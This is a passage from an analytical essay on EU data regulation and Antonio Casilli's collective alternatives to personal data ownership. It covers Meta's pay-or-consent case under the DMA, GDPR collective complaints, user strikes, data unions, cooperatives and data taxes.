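In July 2024, the European Commission, which enforces the DMA, accused Meta of breaking it, Fortune (2024) reported. In November, Meta added a free option with "less personalized" ads and cut the subscription to €5.99 on the web and €7.99 on phones, according to a later Fortune article (2024). Meta says the free option uses 90% less data.

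Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a platform must offer an equivalent but less personalized service to any user who refuses to let it combine her data. In April 2025 the European Commission found that Meta's original offer had breached the DMA and fined the company €200 million. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* explains that the decision covers only March to November 2024, when users had two options.

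The Commission found that Meta could not lawfully limit people to sharing their data or paying, which is a serious problem for the contractualist model. However, the ruling applies only to the largest platforms, and a new ownership law could change the rules.

Meta (2026) has appealed the decision and argues in its compliance report that the less personalized option already goes far beyond what the law requires. Barczentewicz, an outside critic, objects in *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?* to the Commission's willingness to ignore the economic harm that enforcement does to platforms. The objection has some force, because a free service has to earn money somehow, and ads chosen with less data may bring in less. But it is about who should bear the cost of privacy, and does not show that users were choosing freely.

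The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in December that Meta had agreed to revise its choice screens. Since January 2026, anyone who chooses ads must also choose between personalized and less personalized ones.

The European Consumer Organisation, BEUC, considers the new version unlawful too. BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) identifies several ways in which the design steers people towards giving more data:

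- The first screen offers only ads or a subscription, and the less personalized ads appear later.
- Existing users will probably find personalized ads already selected.
- People who choose less personalized ads get breaks that interrupt their browsing.
- Meta describes the benefits of personalized ads but not the tracking behind them.

In the 2024 version, a screen told users they were "all set" before they reached the choice about personalization. BEUC, a campaigning organization that has filed complaints against Meta, thinks it highly likely that the vast majority never got that far, but it inferred this from the design and did not count users. The share of users who pick each option on a neutral screen would be better evidence, and the Commission has said it will collect data on the new offer's uptake.

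The dispute was still unsettled in 2026. Meta's appeal was pending in March, when BEUC asked the Commission to consider further penalties. In June, the EDPB's *Consent* list of documents still included nothing on such offers newer than the 2024 opinion.

The evidence so far suggests that a choice gives users little control when the platform sets the price, writes the descriptions and decides which option comes first. Ownership alone would leave those powers with Meta. This supports Casilli's emphasis on bargaining power, although individual consent rights also mattered a great deal, since regulators used them to win users a third option.

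### What EU law says about data as a commodity

A 2019 EU directive on digital content and services gives consumers legal remedies, for example when a service is faulty, even if they supplied personal data instead of money. But its preamble states that personal data cannot be considered a commodity, because their protection is a fundamental right.

Consumer law takes a similar approach. The Commission warns in its guidance that a company may mislead people if it calls a service "free" without adequately explaining how it will use their data. Meta still describes its version with ads as free of charge. According to BEUC, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice in September 2025 whether advertising a service as free in this way misleads consumers. If the court rules that it does, the law would treat data more openly as a form of payment, but users still would not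 own their data.

Data protection law also limits what a buyer could acquire. Under the GDPR, consent must be as easy to withdraw as to give, so a person who licensed her data by consent could later withdraw it. Companies must also use only the data they strictly need. The Court of Justice has ruled that Meta may not use personal data for advertising without limits on the amount and type of data and the period they cover. Consent does not remove this requirement, so a user could not lawfully sell Meta unlimited use of all her data.

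People don't necessarily need to own their data to claim money for its use. Meta has lost an appeal to stop millions of Facebook users from seeking damages for that use in a competition case, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim*. If the users win, the court will have to decide how much the use of their data was worth.

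## The collective rights Casilli proposes instead of ownership

Casilli has proposed his alternatives separately, in articles, talks and interviews over more than a decade. People already use some of them, such as collective legal complaints, while others, such as local democratic control of data, remain ideas.

### A data authority for data workers

Casilli and Tubaro end their January 2018 article by demanding that the CNIL defend the rights of data workers instead of property in data. It would examine the technical design that lets platforms extract and circulate personal data. It would also ensure that the work of producing and improving data complies with labor law and personal rights, whether paid microworkers or unpaid users of Instagram and Google do it.

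The demand is clearer when applied to microworkers than to users. A microworker can ask for a minimum rate or a proper contract, but Casilli and Tubaro do not specify what labor law would give someone who posts photographs on Instagram. A French data authority also has little power over pay in Madagascar or the Philippines.

Casilli has since turned to measures that suit microworkers better. He wants courts to treat freelance digital workers as employees, and his model is a 2022 ruling in Brazil, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Waiting for Robots*, the 2025 English edition of his book on click work. That ruling ordered Ixia, a data annotation company, to reclassify its "crowdworkers" as employees.

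He also looks to international trade law. The Libération article *IA trois mesures urgentes pour protéger les travailleurs de la donnée* (2023), available on his website, treats AI as a new form of globalization that relies on subcontracting and international supply contracts. Lamoureux (2025) notes in *Antonio A. Casilli, Waiting for Robots* that Casilli praises the European supply-chain law in the book. The European Parliament passed this law in April 2024, and it is meant to prevent human rights violations along companies' supply chains. It could help microworkers, but it gives users no say over their data.

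### Collective complaints under the GDPR

The GDPR already lets people act together. Under Article 80, they can authorize a non-profit organization to complain to a data protection authority or go to court on their behalf. Countries may also let such organizations complain without anyone's authorization. When the regulation took effect in May 2018, Casilli told the newspaper *Libération* that it allowed us to defend our data collectively.

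Laura Aufrère appeared with Casilli in the 2019 talk on regaining control of the internet. That month, in *GDPR : online privacy is a collective issue !*, she and the blogger Calimaq explained why individual consent is not enough. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data from Facebook. About 270,000 people took a personality test and agreed to share their data, and through their contacts the company gathered data on at least 50 million people. Aufrère wants data protection to develop as labor law did, by protecting people who would be weak if they negotiated alone.

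Her article also announced collective complaints by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association. About 10,000 people authorized the association to file a complaint against Google. Noyb, an organization founded by Max Schrems, also filed one. In January 2019 the CNIL fined Google €50 million after finding that it had not informed users properly or obtained valid consent for personalized ads. The Conseil d'État upheld the fine in June 2020.

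The complaint succeeded fairly quickly, but it enforced rights that each of the 10,000 people already had. Nobody bargained with Google over what it could collect, and the fine went to the state. Article 80 makes individual rights easier to use, which is less than the collective negotiation Casilli has in mind.

Collective protection also depends on regulators. *Vers une protection collective des données personnelles* (Annales des Mines, 2022) concluded that the GDPR had not changed the situation of people browsing the web. La Quadrature du Net told an Assemblée nationale hearing in the 2025–26 session that the regulation could threaten the dominance of some large technology companies if authorities actually applied it. The association opposes the European Commission's "digital omnibus" reform, which it fears will weaken the GDPR.

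### Why user strikes fail

In spring 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, people began calling for Facebook users to go on strike. A Boston Globe journalist announced one strike, and a group of friends from several countries organized a 24-hour boycott called "Faceblock" on 11 April. Another call, for 1 May, demanded that Facebook submit to monthly audits and ask for separate consent to each use of people's photos and messages.

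In *Why Facebook users’ “strikes” don’t work (and how can we fix them)?*, Casilli (2018) criticized the organizers of these strikes, even though the users involved described themselves as Facebook's real labor force. He objected that the organizers were journalists, start-up founders and anonymous users who did not belong to any established community and made no contact with elected officials. They expected one heroic individual, he wrote, to start a revolt that the masses would follow.

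Casilli cites campaigns that worked. In 2007, a petition with 50,000 signatures led Facebook to drop Beacon, an advertising program. In 2016, protests in India led the telecommunications regulator to ban Free Basics. He concludes that users succeed mainly through lobbying and litigation, because strikes are burdensome and hard to coordinate. He recommends starting from an existing community, organizing it and choosing tools that suit the goal.

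The small sums involved support his doubts about short boycotts. At €32 a year per European user, Facebook loses about nine cents when one person stays away for a day. If a million people did so, it would lose less than €90,000, and many of them would catch up on their messages the next morning.

Withholding data for longer runs into the data externality. In the two-user model of Acemoglu and colleagues, suppose one user withholds her data and the other goes on sharing. If the correlation between them is ρ, the platform keeps this share of what it would otherwise have learned about the striker:

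ρ²(4 − ρ²) / 4

The share is 23% at a correlation of 0.5 and 65% at 0.9, and it grows as more people share their data. If ten others who are almost identical to her keep sharing equally imperfect data, the platform keeps about 99%. A strike therefore has to include most of the people who resemble one another, and a few strikers spread across the whole population will achieve very little.

Casilli's post also quotes a proposal to solve the coordination problem. Lanier, Weyl and their co-authors imagined a "data labor union" that would control the platform's access to users' data and could call a strike by cutting off that access. Casilli finds this idea of a strike romantic, but he does not explain why cutting off access would fail. He and Lanier's group agree on collective bargaining but disagree over whether the union should bargain for payment per user.

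His evidence against strikes is also selective. He lists campaigns that succeeded but does not count the petitions and lawsuits that failed. One of his own examples, the 2015 revolt in which Reddit users disrupted the site in support of a dismissed employee, was close to a strike. An existing community backed it, so community may matter more than the choice of tactic.

### Unions, cooperatives and "buen vivir"

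In the December 2019 talk by Ertzscheid and colleagues, Casilli describes three ways to take power back from platforms, one of which is union action. He means both actual unions of users, consumers or workers and the habit of defending established social rights in digital settings. He had already listed unions of social network users in his 2013 slides. But the unions he names in 2019 represent people who work through Uber and Deliveroo, and he gives no example of a users' union that has negotiated with a platform.

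Workers have made more progress. In a recent interview, *Behind every algorithm*, Casilli describes a growing number of unions and associations among data workers in Kenya. He also mentions the feminist organization Superrr in Germany and the Alphabet Workers Union in the United States, which brings together office and manual workers. Data rights can help such groups bargain. THEMA's *GDPoweR* describes a project, partly funded by the European Commission, that recovers platform workers' data so that they can negotiate collective agreements and check whether companies keep to them.

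Competition law may limit these collective rights. Casilli warned in a 2020 interview, summarized by Giacomini (2020), that authorities can use antitrust rules to stop independent digital workers from forming unions. The law may treat self-employed people who agree on a price as a cartel. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that protect many collective agreements between self-employed people and the companies they work for. Users would have trouble relying on these guidelines unless the law accepted Casilli's disputed claim that ordinary internet use is labor.

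The second approach is for people to own platforms together in a cooperative. Casilli imagines a "people's Uber" or a "people's Google", and says residents of some communities already own local versions. His argument for this also works well against Koenig. Casilli legally owns his smartphone, but this gives him no say over its design or the content that circulates on it. By the same reasoning, owning your data would give you little control if someone else still owned the software that collects and uses them.

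A taxi cooperative needs drivers and passengers in one city, whereas a social network is useful only if your friends are on it, wherever they live. So the cooperative model is least promising for companies such as Facebook, which hold much of the data Koenig and Casilli are arguing about. A cooperative could also collect too much data, including data about nonmembers.

The last approach, which Casilli calls experimental, draws on "buen vivir", or living well, a philosophy from South and Central America. Ecuador wrote buen vivir into its constitution, and Bolivia passed a law on it in 2012. Under this philosophy, local communities should decide democratically how to use natural resources such as water and minerals, and who gets access to them, without treating them mainly as a source of profit. Casilli asks what it would mean to negotiate access to personal data in the same way.

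He leaves the question open, and the comparison is hard to apply to social ties, because a river runs through particular villages while a friendship between someone in Lyon and someone in Manila has no single locality whose residents could vote on it. The idea works better for data tied to a place, such as readings from a town's street cameras and smart meters. Casilli's "Internet of emission" consists largely of such data, and individual consent protects people least for this kind of data. But a constitutional principle may not change much by itself, since Ecuador and Bolivia both went on extracting oil or gas.

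### Taxing platforms and paying everyone

Casilli has supported taxes on data since at least 2013. That year two senior French officials, Pierre Collin and Nicolas Colin, published a report on taxing the digital economy. In his slides, Casilli says the report recognizes users' "free labor" and proposes a tax on the use of data they generate. The tax would put a value on positive externalities, in this case the benefits users bring to companies without being paid.

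By 2020 Casilli was giving a different reason for taxing data extraction. According to Giacomini's summary, he compared the tax to one on pollution because it would make data more expensive to collect and push companies to collect less.

These two reasons lead to different taxes. If data are a benefit that users provide, the state should claim a share of their value and need not object when companies collect more. If collecting data resembles pollution, the tax should be high enough to reduce it, and revenue will fall as companies collect less. Casilli does not choose between them, though the choice matters a great deal if the revenue is supposed to pay people an income.

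France introduced a 3% digital services tax in 2019 on the largest companies' revenue from targeted advertising and online marketplaces. Because the tax is based on revenue rather than the amount of data collected, it gives platforms only a weak reason to collect less.

Casilli's name for the income has changed. Casilli (2024), in *[Podcast] Extracting Data* proposed a "universal citizenship income" to share the gains from greater efficiency. Casilli (2025), in *[Podcast] Data extractivism* discussed a "digital universal income" that would recognize the contributions of both data workers and users.

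Under Koenig's scheme for selling data, people who keep their data private give up money, whereas under Casilli's proposal they would receive the same income whatever they did online. In a 2019 I'MTech interview, *From personal data to artificial intelligence*, Casilli says that platforms should return the value of data to national or international authorities through taxation "instead of paying individuals for their data on a piecemeal basis".

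It is less clear who would receive the income. Publishers Weekly describes a payment to the public, while Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *Waiting for Robots*, describes a basic level of income for digital workers. An income for French citizens would exclude most of the microworkers whose labor helps justify it. Casilli's mention of international authorities suggests a solution, but he does not describe an authority that could collect the tax and distribute the money.

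The amounts are a bigger problem. A 3% tax on Facebook's annual €32 per European user would raise 96 cents. Even if the state took the full €32, and the same amount from each of nine other platforms, each user would get only about €27 a month. Small sums weaken this proposal, as they do the case for selling data, at least while the money has to come from advertising. Kirkus Reviews reports that the platform tax would cover only part of the cost. Taxing the wider gains from AI could raise far more, but then the income would have little to do with personal data.

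In his recent interviews and book, Casilli has mostly changed his emphasis and has not moved towards private ownership. In 2018 he treated users and microworkers as one group, with the CNIL as its defender. He now concentrates on the people who train and check AI systems, and *Behind every algorithm* does not discuss users' rights over their data.

### Who would decide for users?

Unlike workers in a trade union, platform users have no membership, elected officers or identifiable employer to negotiate with. Casilli expects associations and pressure groups to speak for them, but in 2018 he doubted that digital workers formed a class ready to defend its own interests. In *We need a political subject capable to think an alternative* (2018), he reviews many candidates other theorists proposed, such as the "cognitariat" and the "cybertariat", and asks which could improve its members' conditions.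 He wants states to regulate the large platforms heavily in the meantime, and to leave citizens and civil society much freer to experiment.

An association's claim to represent users matters more when it negotiates for them than when it files a complaint. La Quadrature du Net could act for 10,000 people because it was asking the CNIL to apply existing law. If it had negotiated new terms with Google, those terms would have affected tens of millions of people in France who had never chosen it to represent them. A French union must win at least 10% of the votes in a company's workplace elections to negotiate there as a representative union. Casilli proposes no comparable test for an association of users.

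He also does not say whether a collective decision could override one person's refusal. Labor law suggests a partial answer, because a collective agreement often sets a minimum that individuals can improve on. An agreement on data could forbid certain uses for everyone and leave each person free to refuse more. It would override some people's consent, but with good reason, since a rule against collecting data on contacts would have stopped 270,000 people from exposing the data of 50 million others.

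Collective rights are harder to apply when the collective wants to share data and one of its members does not. Suppose a town votes to give its residents' travel data to a transport company, and one resident objects. In his 2014 essay, Casilli calls for individual freedoms to be built into the design of digital systems, which suggests that he would let her refuse. But as in Koenig's market, her refusal would achieve little if the other residents' data revealed her movements anyway.

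### Is a common resource still property?

Casilli often describes data as something people hold in common. In the I’MTech interview, he says that we are small-scale data workers rather than small-scale owners of data, and that personal data belong "to everyone and no one". According to Lamoureux, the 2025 book calls data a collective good that users and workers should share fairly.

To share a good fairly, someone has to keep outsiders from taking it and decide who gets the proceeds. Owners normally have both powers, so Casilli's proposal brings back some property in collective form. This does not contradict his objection to a sole owner, since a common resource need not be for sale. But it brings him close to Bellanger's plan for undivided common data, and he needs to answer Koenig's worry that the state would end up in control.

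Koenig could also object to Casilli's phrase "everyone and no one", since platforms can freely take what belongs to no one. A common resource avoids this only if an institution can enforce the rules of access, and Casilli acknowledges in the same interview that such institutions "must still be invented".
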